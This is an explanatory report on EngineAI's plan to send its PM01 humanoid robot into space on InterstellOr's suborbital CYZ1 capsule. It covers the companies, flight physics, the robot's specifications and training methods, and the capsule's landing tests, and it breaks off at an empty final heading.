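# EngineAI's plan to send its PM01 humanoid robot into space

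## What was announced in January 2026, and by whom

The Humanoid Robot Astronaut Exploration Program is a joint project of two young Chinese companies. EngineAI, in Shenzhen, makes humanoid robots, and InterstellOr, in Beijing, is developing a reusable capsule to take paying passengers on short trips into space. They want to send up PM01, a light general-purpose humanoid that EngineAI has sold since December 2024.

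EngineAI announced the programme on 26 January 2026, four days after InterstellOr put the same robot on its list of early passengers for a flight it hopes to make in 2028. InterstellOr presented PM01 as a tourist on a trip of twenty or thirty minutes, including a few minutes of weightlessness, while EngineAI wrote about repairs outside space stations and bases on the Moon, and gave no dates.

### Two start-ups and a great many names

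Zhao Tongyang founded EngineAI in October 2023 and is its chief executive, according to the company's press release about its new factory (EngineAI, 2026). In *可以凌空飞踢!中国人形机器人走上世界舞台*, a People's Daily profile of the company, 杨 dates Zhao's first robot firm to 2016, when by his own account he had no technology, money or team. In 2020 his engineers cut the price of a four-legged robot from well over 100,000 yuan to between 30,000 and 40,000. He also founded the start-up Dogotix and ran the humanoid programme at the electric-car maker XPeng before leaving to set up EngineAI, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for 'worker robot'*. The company's first humanoid, SE01, appeared in the autumn of 2024 and drew attention for its lifelike walk. Its next, PM01, is 1.38 metres tall and weighs about 40 kg, according to Ngo (2026) in *China to send world's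 first humanoid robot into space*. By January 2026 EngineAI had a core team of 180 people with an average age of about 30.

InterstellOr is a few months older. *SZ robot among China's 1st commercial space tourists* (Wei, 2026) gives its founding date as January 2023. Its founder and chief executive, Lei Shiqing, has a degree in journalism and communication and later did postgraduate work in human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines fit together, according to KrASIA's *Interstellor is pioneering the future of space tourism with reusable spacecraft*. The technical staff come from China's state crewed programme. The chief designer, Zhang Minjie, worked on the state's new-generation crewed spaceship at the China Academy of Space Technology, according to China Daily's *For some intrepid travelers, sky will not be limit* (Zhao Lei, 2026). InterstellOr says it has regulatory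 clearance to pursue commercial crewed flight. Until now, the Chinese state has carried out most of the country's crewed spaceflight itself.

EngineAI's partner appears under several English names, which a reader could mistake for different companies. Its Chinese name is Chuanyuezhe (穿越者), roughly "one who passes through", and its capsule, CYZ1, is named after the initials. The company calls itself InterstellOr in English, while EngineAI's English site calls it "Transcenders". ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector Accelerates as InterstellOr Unveils Passenger Flight Roadmap in Beijing* (2026) uses "Beijing Traveler Manned Space Technology", and other outlets use "Interstellar". Dao Insights' *China reveals reusable crewed spacecraft ready for space tourism by 2028* calls the capsule "Crosser 1" and gives the company a different Chinese name, which belongs to a Chengdu firm.

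EngineAI also has a Chinese name, Zhongqing (众擎), which refers to many people lifting something together. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported the deal as one between "Zhongqing Robotics" and "Chuanyuezhe", without using either company's English name. A machine-translated newsflash, GMT8 Press' *Multiple robotic arms and the Voyager team have reached a deep strategic* (2026), garbles the names further. It calls the spacecraft maker "Voyager", and calls EngineAI "Robosen Robotics" in the text and "multiple robotic arms" in the headline. All of these names refer to the same two companies, and both reports describe the same agreement.

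### Getting to space and staying there

Space has no natural edge because the air thins out gradually. It is usually said to begin at the Kármán line, 100 km above sea level, a boundary Jones (2026) calls arbitrary in *Chinese space tourism startup eyes 2028 for 1st crewed mission*. Crossing that line is much easier than staying above it, and nearly everything in dispute about PM01's trip depends on that difference.

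A falling object drops about 5 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by about 5 metres over 8 km. A craft travelling sideways at nearly 8 km per second therefore falls only as fast as the ground curves away beneath it, so it keeps circling the Earth in orbital flight. A craft on a suborbital flight reaches space without that sideways speed, so it slows as it rises and then falls back like a thrown ball.

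CYZ1 is a suborbital craft. According to Zhao, a small rocket will carry it to about 70 km and release it, after which it will coast past the Kármán line and give its passengers about three minutes of weightlessness. To peak at around 110 km, the capsule needs an upward speed of roughly 0.9 km per second at release. It would then climb for about a minute and a half and take as long to fall back to that height, which matches Zhao's figure. The company says CYZ1 could reach 200 km, which would give about five and a half minutes of weightlessness. An orbital craft needs some thirty times as much energy per kilogram and has to lose all of it on the way home, mostly as heat. The International Space Station and China's Tiangong both orbit at around 400 km, twice the height the company says CYZ1 could reach, and travel much faster than it could.

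This weightlessness is called microgravity. At 100 km, gravity is still about 97 per cent as strong as on the ground, but the cabin and everyone in it are falling together, so nothing presses a passenger into the seat. The effect lasts as long as the free fall, which is minutes on a suborbital flight and months or years in orbit.

EngineAI relies on the term "extravehicular work", which means work outside a spacecraft, in vacuum. People doing it wear a suit that supplies air, pressure and cooling. A spacewalk at a space station commonly takes six hours or more, so it could not fit into three minutes.

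### 22 January: a seat

On Thursday 22 January, InterstellOr held an event in Chengdu, where it showed a full-scale test cabin of CYZ1 that it had dropped from just over three metres four days earlier to test the landing system. According to Wei's report of the company's press release from the same day, PM01 would be among the first group of tourists on China's first commercial spaceflight, in 2028.

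The human passengers include Li Licheng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering; the film actor Huang Jingyu; Liu Baiqi, head of the rocket firm Galactic Energy; and Qiu Heng, marketing chief of AgiBot, another robotics start-up. Qiu signed up in November 2023 and holds the number 001. The Standard's *Chinese actor Huang Jingyu becomes passenger 009 on suborbital spacecraft Crosser 1* adds the poet Lin Xiaoyan, the retail executive Xie Meng and a space blogger who writes as "NASA Lover". It lists "humanoid robot PM01 Xiao Qing" between Qiu and the founder of an explorers' club, and counts the robot among more than 20 "paid space tourists". When Zhao covered the event, InterstellOr did not disclose whether all passengers had to pay, so it is unclear whether EngineAI paid for the robot's seat.

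Wei wrote that Li, Qiu and the others would be on the inaugural flight, but not everyone on the list can be. CYZ1 has six seats, and Ma and Peng reported in *China startup Interstellor targets 2028 debut for commercial crewed flight* that the bookings filled more than three spacecraft. Zhao likewise wrote of seats on the "first few" flights. PM01 is in InterstellOr's first group of customers, which will need at least four launches, and the robot could go on any of them. The company also plans two uncrewed test flights before the first crewed one. A robot would be a natural occupant for these, but the accounts of the January event do not put PM01 on either.

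The robot was a small part of that day's news. The next morning, Pearlman (2026) posted InterstellOr's description of itself on a space history forum, in *interstellOr suborbital spaceflights in China*. The description covers three planned spacecraft and doesn't mention robots. The passenger list that China Daily published in Chinese and English names only people. Zhao, Ma and Peng, and Jones covered the capsule as a spaceflight story and didn't mention PM01.

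### 26 January: a worker

EngineAI's announcement came out the following Monday. The English version on its website, EngineAI (2026), is dated 10 April but is evidently a translation of the January text, because the GMT8 Press newsflash of 26 January, which garbles names, opens with the same sentences in the same order.

The company describes PM01 as an "embodied general intelligence agent". Embodied intelligence is the usual Chinese industry term for AI that perceives and acts through a physical body. PM01 is to be the "core platform" of the programme, and EngineAI lists three kinds of work for robots in space: "extravehicular station maintenance, hazardous area inspection, and long-term stationing". It also writes of using the resources of space, building lunar bases and exploring deep space, with humans and robots as "space companions". The stated goal is for PM01 to become the "world's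 first humanoid robot astronaut". Whether it would be the first depends on how that title is defined, because other humanoid robots have already been aboard the International Space Station.

*Humanoid Robots Head to Space! ENGINEAI, Interstellor Form Strategic Partnership*, published by the car-industry news service Gasgoo, gives a somewhat more technical account of the announcement. It says the two teams had already carried out several rounds of joint simulation and risk assessment. They would next adapt PM01 to the space environment and tune its algorithms for "on-orbit tasks", so that the project could move from validation on the ground to experiments in space. Internet Info Agency went a little further, saying the programme aimed to validate the robot in inspection and maintenance outside a spacecraft.

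One reason the announcement gives for the plan is safety. A person working outside a station depends on a suit, and a puncture or a failed pump can kill. A robot needs no air or food, and if it drifts off or burns out, its owners lose only a machine. A robot could also be the first to enter a damaged or contaminated compartment. The argument is stronger for long stays, because a crew in orbit or on the Moon uses up supplies that have to be launched, while a robot could look after an empty outpost between visits. EngineAI envisions robots doing the most dangerous jobs while people set the goals and provide the judgement, and it does not talk of replacing astronauts.

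This is a good argument for robots in general, but it isn't a reason to choose a humanoid like PM01. A mechanical arm on a station's hull keeps an astronaut indoors just as well as a humanoid would. EngineAI leaves out the usual argument for humanoids, which is that stations have handrails, hatches and tools made for human bodies, so a machine of the same shape could use them as they are.

The other reason is that building robots for space might improve robots on Earth. Space combines vacuum, microgravity, radiation and extreme temperature swings, with no technician within reach. A warehouse robot can still be useful if someone has to fix a fault every week or two. The makers of a space robot would have to find that fault beforehand or build a robot that detects and handles it without help. What they learned about reliability and unsupervised decisions would also be useful for robots in mines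 or chemical plants. Gasgoo reported the same hope, that lessons from space would help upgrade industrial robots on Earth.

However, the robot can bring lessons back to Earth only if it experiences the hardships EngineAI names. A flight on CYZ1, the only one on offer, would expose it to just one of the four, microgravity, for a few minutes, along with the shaking of launch and the bump of landing. The cabin has to keep tourists alive, so its air and tolerable temperature would also protect the robot from vacuum and extreme heat and cold. The trip would take less than half an hour, so the robot would receive very little radiation.

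EngineAI's announcement does not mention the tourist flight. It does not contain the words "2028", "CYZ1" or "suborbital", or refer to passengers or tourists. The seat's link to the programme is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, since the robot and the partner are the same and the announcements came four days apart. The companies probably see the tourist flight as a first step and the repair work as a distant aim, but neither said so in January.

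InterstellOr's own plans suggest that taking a robot to a space station or the Moon is still years away. In the text that Pearlman posted, CYZ1 goes up and comes back down, CYZ2 is an orbital craft for living and working in microgravity that could also dock with other vehicles, and CYZ3 is for the Moon. Lei told the audience in Chengdu that CYZ2 should make its first crewed flight around 2032. CYZ2 is the earliest craft in these plans that could take a robot to a space station, and that date is about four years after the trip for which PM01 has a seat. The text gives no date for CYZ3.

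### How "space" became "orbit"

News reports differed depending on which company's announcement they drew on. Wei and The Standard used InterstellOr's and described a robot tourist, without mentioning an exploration programme. Gasgoo, Internet Info Agency and Ngo used EngineAI's, directly or through other outlets, and described a robot worker, without mentioning the 2028 flight.

Without a description of the flight, readers could not tell how short the trip would be, and some writers made their own assumptions. *China unveils plans to send a humanoid into space* (Edwards, 2026), published on 29 January, said that EngineAI wanted to send PM01 "into orbit". The word "orbit" does not appear in EngineAI's English text. The mistake was to read the list of future jobs as a description of the flight. Those jobs included maintaining the outside of a space station, which would require going into orbit,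 and Gasgoo also mentioned "on-orbit tasks".

The claim to be first also became stronger as foreign media repeated it. EngineAI had claimed only that a Chinese-made humanoid was setting its sights on space exploration for the first time, and had presented being first in the world as an ambition. Ngo's headline of 2 February for the Vietnamese site VnExpress said China was going to send the "world's first humanoid robot into space". Xalq Qazeti's *World's first robot astronaut*, an Azerbaijani repost of a story from the technology site Interesting Engineering, said the mission "will deploy" PM01, although there was not yet a mission with a launch date.

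Even reporters who never mentioned the robot could blur the difference between suborbital and orbital flight. Sixth Tone's *China Startup Starts Selling Spaceflights at $430,000 a Seat* (2026) correctly described InterstellOr's flight as suborbital, but compared its price with the roughly $50 million that SpaceX charges for "comparable trips". SpaceX's private passengers actually go into orbit and stay for days. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ robot among China's 1st commercial space tourists* (2026), a local newspaper story on a government website, made the distinction correctly and explained that orbital tourism is more complex and costly. It is also one of the few sources that both mentioned PM01 and clearly explained suborbital flight.

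### The missing details

The announcements contain very little that anyone could check, although the programme's makers describe it as officially launched. EngineAI gave no flight date, budget or division of costs between the partners. It promised to keep improving PM01's "adaptability to space environments" but did not name any part it would change, such as the battery, joints, lubricants or electronics. Gasgoo mentioned "multiple rounds of rigorous ground testing" but gave no results and did not say whether the robot had been inside a vacuum chamber or only in a laboratory hall.

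The largest gap in the announcement is that InterstellOr named PM01 as a passenger without saying what it would do on board. The robot might float around the cabin and film the others, run a short experiment on how its arms behave when its feet are unsupported, or stay strapped to a seat for the whole flight with its battery disconnected. The experiment would produce data that EngineAI could use for later work in space, while a flight spent strapped in would produce a photograph and some vibration measurements. Neither company said who would control the robot or whether it would be switched on, which matters for safety because a 40 kg machine with powerful joints would be sharing 21 cubic metres with up to five people.

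Later statements have not filled these gaps. EngineAI added no date or technical detail when it put the English text online in April. Its 29 May release, about the start of mass production at its Shenzhen factory, credits PM01 with the first front flip by a humanoid robot. The release lists commercial services, education, scientific research and manufacturing, but not space, as the fields in which the company works with partners.

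InterstellOr has released news more steadily, all of it about the capsule and its customers. On 10 November 2026, *穿越者：已面向火箭企业启动商业载人发射服务合作伙伴常态化招标工作* (第一财经, 2026), a short item from the business news service Yicai, reported that the company had opened a standing tender for Chinese rocket firms to provide 30 crewed launches. Two weeks later, *太空旅游令人期待* (朱, 2026), an Economic Daily article on space tourism, still gave "around 2028" for the first crewed flight, counted more than 20 booked passengers and, like the Yicai item, did not mention PM01.

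## What PM01 has shown on the ground

PM01 moves well on two legs. EngineAI publishes detailed figures for the robot's legs and motors but lists no hands, and almost everything it has done in public has been walking, running or acrobatics. There is little evidence that PM01 has the other skills repair work needs.

### The machine

EngineAI sells PM01 in two editions, both 1.4 metres tall with an arm span of 1.44 metres. The business edition weighs about 42 kg with its battery and has 23 degrees of freedom, or independent directions in which its joints can move. The education edition is slightly heavier and has 24. The hardware can reach a little over 2 metres per second, and the waist turns through 320 degrees, so the robot can face backwards without moving its feet.

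PM01's battery can be swapped quickly, lasts nearly two hours and takes about as long to recharge. It probably holds a little under half a kilowatt-hour, based on its 10,000 mAh capacity and the charger's 54.6 volts, which means the robot draws about 250 watts on average. One charge is plenty for a half-hour trip on CYZ1, but a six-hour spacewalk would use up more than three batteries, and a person or machine would have to change them.

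Of PM01's two editions, only the education edition's specification includes two depth cameras, which measure distance, one in the head and one at the waist. Both editions have a four-core processor, but the education edition adds an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, a compact computer for running neural networks. EngineAI did not specify an edition in its January announcement, but a robot meant to act on its own would need the cameras and probably the extra computer.

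Published figures for the strength of PM01's joints differ. EngineAI advertises a peak torque of 130 newton-metres, enough to hold about 13 kg at the end of a one-metre lever. Its motor table lists 145 newton-metres for the larger motor and gives 130 as the torque per kilogram of motor. Maverick Drone's reseller listing, *EngineAI PM01 EDU Bipedal Robot*, gives 300 newton-metres. The table is the most believable of these, because 145 newton-metres from a 1.1 kg motor is about 130 per kilogram.

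PM01 went on sale on 24 December 2024 from 88,000 yuan, the Chinese technology news site DoNews reported that day. The Robot Report converted this to $12,000 and said both editions would cost the same until the end of March 2025. The price was very low for a humanoid and is also low for space hardware, so losing a PM01 on a test flight would cost its owners little.

### No hands in the specification

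The PM01's 23 degrees of freedom consist of six in each leg, five in each arm and one in the waist, which leaves none for fingers. The education edition has a 24th, probably in the head. EngineAI offers buyers low-level access to the hardware, so a laboratory could attach a gripper, but the standard machine has no listed way to grip a tool.

PM01's arms are also a limitation. Putting a spanner on a bolt requires control of six quantities, three for position and three for orientation, and an arm with five degrees of freedom cannot set all six freely. PM01 can partly compensate by turning its waist or shifting its feet, as long as it is standing on a floor. A human arm has seven degrees of freedom, so a person can also move the elbow out of the way while keeping the hand still.

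Other humanoids have more suitable equipment. *Being-M0.7* (2026), a study of whole-body manipulation, used a G1, a humanoid from the rival Chinese maker Unitree, with seven degrees of freedom in each arm and a pair of dexterous hands. Unitree was already selling the G1 with three-fingered hands for $16,000 and five-fingered hands for $21,000 when PM01 appeared at the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2025, according to *Humanoid Robot Price Break*, a news item from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. EngineAI's larger robot, the 75 kg T800, has three-fingered hands with seven degrees of freedom each, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission. If EngineAI wanted to repair a space station with one of its existing robots, the T800 would be the more natural candidate.

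### How a robot learns to walk or flip

Engineers usually teach a robot a somersault from a recording of a person doing one, rather than programming it joint by joint. Cameras record the movement by tracking markers on the person's body, and engineers then adjust the recording to the robot's proportions. EngineAI says it trains PM01's network on this kind of motion-capture data.

Next comes reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Inside a physics simulator, a neural network called a policy receives the robot's joint angles, joint speeds and tilt, and puts out a target angle for every joint, typically 50 or 100 times a second. A simple controller turns each target into a torque:

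torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

The joint therefore behaves like a damped spring with stiffness Kp. After each step, the simulator awards points. A typical reward for copying a movement is exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the gap between the robot's pose and the recorded one and σ sets how strict the scoring is. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and drops to almost 0 for a bad one. The engineers also subtract points for falling or jerky motion. The training program then adjusts the network to raise its total score over the movement. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, so a policy can gain years of experience within days.

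EngineAI also uses what it calls adversarial learning. In the usual form of this method, a second network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from the human recordings, and training rewards the policy when the second network can't tell them apart. This can produce a human-looking gait without specifying every detail.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, taught PM01 to fall safely. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to settle on a stable solution, but that it worked once they gave the policy recordings of human falls to imitate.

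No simulator matches the real robot exactly, so engineers vary the physics during training. They change the floor's friction, the weight of the limbs, the strength of the motors and the delay in the signals, and they give the simulated robot random shoves. A policy that works under all these variations has a fair chance of working on the real robot, whose true values should fall within the ranges used in training. The engineers then copy the policy onto the robot and test whether it stays upright.

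### Why the training stops at the cabin door

This variation works only within the range the engineers chose. Friction might vary severalfold, but gravity normally stays at or near its Earth value and there is always a floor, so weightlessness lies far outside that range.

A standing PM01 has to push on the floor with about 410 newtons to hold up its 42 kg. Under the spring formula, that force comes from setting joint targets slightly beyond the joints' current positions. If the robot's weight vanished, its legs would first straighten towards those targets and kick it off the floor. A tenth of a second at the original force would send it upwards at about 1 metre per second. The policy would then move the feet to restore balance, but they would have nothing to push against. The robot would also lose track of which way is down, because walking robots work this out partly from accelerometers,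 which read close to zero in free fall.

Much smaller changes already cause trouble on Earth. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (Lu, 2026) reports that general-purpose controllers for copying human movement are trained only on flat ground. Its new controller, which also trained on varied terrain, succeeded in 81.3 per cent of terrain tests, 4.3 times the rate of the best existing controller tested. The older controller therefore succeeded only about 19 per cent of the time once the ground was no longer flat.

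Even a simple arm movement can work less well on a real robot than in simulation. In *Humanoid Factors* (2026), an operator guided a Unitree G1's arm by hand through 99 examples of moving a pencil tip to a target box, and the researchers trained a model to imitate them. They checked the results against Fitts' law, which predicts how much longer people take to reach a target as it gets smaller or farther away. On the real robot, performance was much worse than in simulation and no longer followed Fitts' law. Raising the stiffness Kp from 60 to 80 improved the success rate but did not fix the mismatch with Fitts' law. The researchers pointed to gravity and friction but cautioned against blaming any single component.

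EngineAI could train a new policy for zero gravity by changing one number in the simulator. Testing that policy on the real robot would be harder, because a laboratory on the ground cannot provide minutes of free fall. PM01's existing skills are therefore no evidence that it can move usefully in a weightless cabin, though they do show that EngineAI knows the method it would have to use.

### The demonstrations

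PM01 is best known for the forward somersault that EngineAI published on video in early 2025. The somersault was partly scripted. Engineers choose the sequence for this kind of movement beforehand, and the control policy makes rapid corrections by itself so that the robot lands on its feet. A person probably gave the signal to start, since the robot comes with a handheld remote control. The same applies to the "Axe Dance", the greeting and the running that EngineAI shows on its product page.

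The evidence for PM01's somersault includes a research paper as well as a promotional video. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the National University of Singapore, had PM01 do front flips and cut its power in mid-air to see how it would survive the crash. This is good evidence that the robot can do the movement, but it isn't fully independent, because four of the paper's fifteen authors worked for EngineAI, including its founder and Annan Tang, its head of motion control.

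A flip also distinguishes PM01 less than it did in early 2025. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a single training set-up with shared settings to teach a humanoid aerial cartwheels, spin kicks and flip kicks. Such acrobatics had previously needed separate tuning for each movement.

The best evidence of PM01's autonomy comes from the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, where it patrolled a crowded hall and used its own neural network to avoid people, according to 翁 (2026) in *众擎全栈升级，WRC全球首发“仿人脑”具身智能引擎EngineAI Awaken*. The article, published on a Shenzhen news site with photographs supplied by EngineAI, gives no figures for distance covered, collisions, or how often a person had to step in. Unlike a video, though, the event let visitors watch the robot in surroundings that EngineAI did not fully control.

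At the same event, a T800, not PM01, picked up small gifts and tossed them to visitors. Three months later, Tao photographed a humanoid scooping popcorn into a container at EngineAI's developer conference in Shenzhen (Tao, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robot maker, funds pledge at least 1b yuan*). The caption does not include the robot's model or whether someone was operating it remotely. The article also reports the founder's statement that a partner, Duolun Technology, had used T800 and PM01 to develop applications for directing traffic and teaching road safety. These are real uses, but directing traffic does not require a robot to grip objects.

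Some viewers have doubted EngineAI's videos. A December 2025 video showed the company's T800 robot kicking its founder, Zhao Tongyang, to the ground, and many people called it staged or edited. Zhao told the news site iFeng (2026), in *被自家机器人踹飞后，众擎创始人赵同阳回应*, that the kick was real and that it hurt. The video doesn't show PM01, but the dispute is a reason to give more weight to what outsiders have seen or measured.

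### What happens when PM01 falls over

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most informative published work on the physical robot. They wanted to protect the robot with a soft material that stays flexible in normal use and stiffens within a fraction of a millisecond when something hits it. When they dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre, a 12 mm layer of it cut the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons.

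They then simulated 1,300 falls, caused by shoves, power cuts, obstacles and slips, to find where a humanoid hits the ground, and put the padding there. An unpadded PM01 was severely damaged after one or two dynamic falls, with cracked housings, broken circuit boards and jammed motors. A padded PM01 went through more than thirty falls without visible damage or loss of function, and also survived a tumble down a long staircase and a drop from a second-storey platform. The median pressure at the points of impact fell from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals.

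The unpadded result matters more for a flight with passengers. A PM01 that breaks when it slips sideways might not withstand a hard landing unless someone straps it in properly. Padding would help, and it would also protect the other passengers. When the robot's arm struck a punching bag, the protector reduced the maximum pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. But the material may perform differently at other temperatures, and the cameras remain exposed. The researchers were trying to make robots safer around people on the ground, and they tested PM01 for falls, not for tool use or repairs.

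Another study, *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026), tested PM01 only in simulation. The simulated robot responded to random inputs with varied movements and fought a copy of itself. It stayed stable, which suggests that the method suits PM01's proportions.

### The models of November 2026

EngineAI has put more effort into the robot's "brain" since the space announcement. Zhao Tongyang told iFeng in August that this work took over 60 per cent of research and development spending. That month the company introduced EngineAI Awaken, a five-layer software architecture. The reasoning part runs twice a second and movement control runs 100 times a second, so the robot can correct its balance without waiting for the reasoning part to finish.

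Two models followed at the developer conference on 25 November, which the business outlet 伯虎财经 (2026) described in *从技术深耕到生态共创*. One of them, EngineAI-BFM, handles movement. BFM stands for behaviour foundation model, a single controller that can guide a robot through many movements without retraining for each, according to the CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*, which describes a similar system. EngineAI trained its version on nearly 5,000 hours of human movement and says it works on both PM01 and T800.

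The company also says the model lets a robot steadily carry more than 35 kg, but doesn't specify which robot did so. It was probably the T800, because Humanoid.Guide's catalogue entry *PM01*, which is marked as unverified, lists PM01's strength as 15 kg, and 35 kg would be more than four-fifths of PM01's own weight.

Awaken-HI is the more relevant model for repair work, because it is meant to let a robot carry out tasks. EngineAI trains it directly on recordings of human movement. When the company increased these from 5,000 to 50,000 hours, the success rate in tests on real robots rose from 56.7 to 90 per cent. The published account omits the robot, the tasks and the number of attempts. The percentages match 17 and 27 successes out of 30. If there were 30 attempts, the improvement is probably genuine, but the true success rate after training on 50,000 hours could be from about 74 to 97 per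 cent.

In August EngineAI had announced a higher figure of more than 98 per cent on long sequences of actions, after two hours of set-up and fine-tuning on the robot. It did not name those tasks either. The two figures need not conflict, since a robot can do very well at one task it has just practised and worse across a mix of tasks.

At either success rate, the chance of completing a job falls as the number of steps grows. If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step repair would succeed about 35 per cent of the time, rising to 82 per cent if each step succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On the ground, a robot that drops a screw can usually pick it up and try again, but outside a space station the screw floats away.

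### Autonomy and the unpublished tests

The publicity for the space programme credited PM01 with "autonomous decision-making", which could cover several abilities. PM01 keeps its balance without help, and its patrol in Beijing suggests that it can find its way around people. It is much harder to decide that a panel is damaged, choose a repair and notice that the repair has failed, and EngineAI has not published a demonstration of PM01 doing any of these.

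EngineAI's new inspection system comes closest to what the company promised for space. A robot using it plans a route through a factory, takes the lift, carries out checks and flags anything abnormal. The system works with a cloud service, and its published description includes no error rates. EngineAI's urban navigation system has run stably for more than 200 hours among stairs, escalators and crowds. At the same conference, the company launched a platform for whole-body teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Teleoperation might be a more realistic choice than autonomy for a first repair robot.

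Zhao Tongyang is fairly cautious about the general ability of robots on Earth. He told iFeng that robots had reached human speed and accuracy in one or two settings this year, but that a home might require a thousand tasks or more, which would be very hard for current models. EngineAI's factory work, which involved loading and carrying, was at an early stage.

Neither company has published results from the ground tests and joint simulations that Gasgoo reported in January. The fall tests in Singapore were rigorous but addressed a different problem. A useful account of space testing would include the vibration the robot withstood, how its battery behaved at low pressure, and how a policy trained without gravity performed. The partners may have such data, but until they release some, the reported tests add little to the case that PM01 is ready.

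### Somersaults and screws

A somersault is a serious engineering achievement because the motors have to deliver a lot of power in a fraction of a second, the joints have to withstand the landing, and the control loop has to correct errors quickly. A robot that can do one has a sound body and a good movement controller, both of which a working robot needs.

But the task tolerates errors that repair work does not. The floor is flat and hard, the robot's weight is known, and the movement is the same every time. Landing a few centimetres off the mark does not matter, whereas a connector a few millimetres out of line will not go in, and pushing harder may break it. Repair work requires the robot to find an object whose exact position is unknown, detect when contact begins and adjust its force, which depends on hands, touch and vision far more than on powerful legs.

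Beijing Daily's *北京人形发布通用全身控制模型* (2026) describes the same gap across the industry. Many humanoids can reproduce dances and gymnastics but struggle with loads, shoves and uneven ground, and most remain in laboratories and exhibitions. The article also shows the gap narrowing. Robots from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center tidied a meeting room in a single unedited take, moving chairs and squatting to pick up balls of paper. Their controller senses contact from the current in the joints, without separate force sensors.

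EngineAI could easily set up a comparable test for PM01. It could fit the robot with hands, give it an unfamiliar panel to open and a part to replace, and publish the number of attempts and failures. The test could take place in Shenzhen, years before a seat on a spacecraft became available.

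## What tests of the CYZ1 spacecraft show, and what its flight would offer

CYZ1 has been lifted by crane but has not flown. In January 2026 InterstellOr dropped a full-size test capsule about 3 metres to test its landing system, and has since reported a test of one part of its escape system. CYZ1 still needs a rocket, a series of test flights and official approval before anyone can board. InterstellOr hopes to have all of these by about 2028.

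### The capsule and its missing rocket

The finished craft should weigh about 8 tonnes and measure 4 metres across, with six seats, a hatch and several windows. Zhao described a crew module with a standby escape capsule, but according to China in Space's *Test Tourism Space Capsule Conducts First Drop Evaluations* (2026), the escape system shares the cabin's 21 cubic metres with the passengers. The full volume is 3.5 cubic metres per seat, about the cargo space of a small delivery van, and the escape system takes up some of that.

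After the rocket releases it at about 70 km, the capsule would coast over the top of its arc, slow down as it fell into thicker air, and open its parachutes a few kilometres up. It would spend much of the 20 to 30 minute trip under the parachutes, because falling the last 5 km at 8 metres per second takes about ten minutes. A burst of compressed gas would soften the landing.

InterstellOr doesn't build rockets, and in November 2026 it was still inviting Chinese firms to bid for its launches. Yicai reported that the company would choose suppliers through open selection and negotiation, then sign contracts and pay deposits. The rocket has to supply roughly 2 km per second of velocity, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Reaching orbit takes more than 9 km per second, and several private Chinese firms already launch satellites.

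Joining the capsule to a rocket is the harder job. The capsule's designers can't determine how much the rocket will shake, how fast it will accelerate or which warning signs should trigger an escape until they know which rocket they will use. Lei Shiqing, InterstellOr's chief executive, explained her timing in *对话穿越者雷诗情* (2026), an interview with the investment news site 投中网. When she founded the company in 2023, she expected Chinese reusable rockets to be ready for their first flights within three or four years, so that joint tests with her capsule could take place around 2028. She also wants to fly passengers around then.

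### A fall of 3 metres

InterstellOr built the test capsule mainly to test the landing, according to 环球网's *国内首艘全尺寸商业载人飞船试验舱合舱,焊缝合格率100%* (2025). When engineers joined the capsule's sections that November, they checked every weld with ultrasound and X-rays, and all the welds passed. But the 5-tonne capsule is still some way from being a spacecraft, and its windows are only painted on.

According to China in Space, the engineers first hung the capsule from a crane in late December and released compressed gas through a nozzle in its base. They were checking whether the jet would point mostly downwards and whether it would tip the capsule over. They improved the control computers, repeated the test in early January, and dropped the capsule on 18 January.

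InterstellOr chose the 3-metre drop to reproduce the steady speed of a capsule under its main parachute, according to Xinhua's *China's commercial crewed spacecraft test capsule completes land-buffering verification* (2026). Something that falls 3 metres hits the ground at √(2 × 9.8 × 3), or about 7.7 metres per second. The gas jet pushed upwards while an energy-absorbing structure under the base took up the rest of the impact. China in Space mentions a dozen airbags, which are probably part of that structure. InterstellOr said afterwards that the capsule was intact and its equipment still worked.

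The January accounts gave no figure for the landing jolt. In August, 千龙网's *从童年饼干，到宇宙饼干* (2026), a promotional article about a biscuit manufacturer who had booked a seat, put it at under 5 g, or five times normal weight. That is plausible, because stopping from 7.7 metres per second at a steady 5 g takes about 60 cm, which a gas jet and airbags could provide together. But a real landing isn't perfectly steady, and without the accelerometer record nobody outside the company can tell whether the load briefly went higher.

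InterstellOr also strapped an egg into one of the seats, and it survived. This is only weak evidence that the load was as low as InterstellOr claims. An egg weighs about 60 grams and its shell can take a force of roughly 30 newtons, so a well-supported egg should withstand an acceleration of about 50 g, ten times the claimed load.

If the 5 g figure is right, the landing should not damage PM01. The seat would push on the 42 kg robot with about 2,100 newtons for a sixth of a second, which is much gentler than the falls onto hard ground that cracked its housings in the Singapore experiments. Its arms and legs would need restraints as well as its body, because the joints go slack when the power is off.

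The drop began at the point where the parachutes would already have slowed the capsule, so it did not test them. The capsule also fell straight down, but in a wind of 8 metres per second, a capsule under a parachute travels sideways as fast as it sinks and may tip over on landing. The finished craft is heavier, at 8 tonnes, and unless it sheds some of that mass on the way, the landing system will have to absorb 60 per cent more energy than it did in January. The engineers also knew exactly when the capsule would hit the ground, whereas in flight a sensor has to determine this and fire the gas at the right moment.

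China in Space expects more drops from greater heights. Ma and Peng said they could not independently verify the company's claims about the test, including that it is the third private firm in the world to master this kind of landing.

### What InterstellOr still has to test

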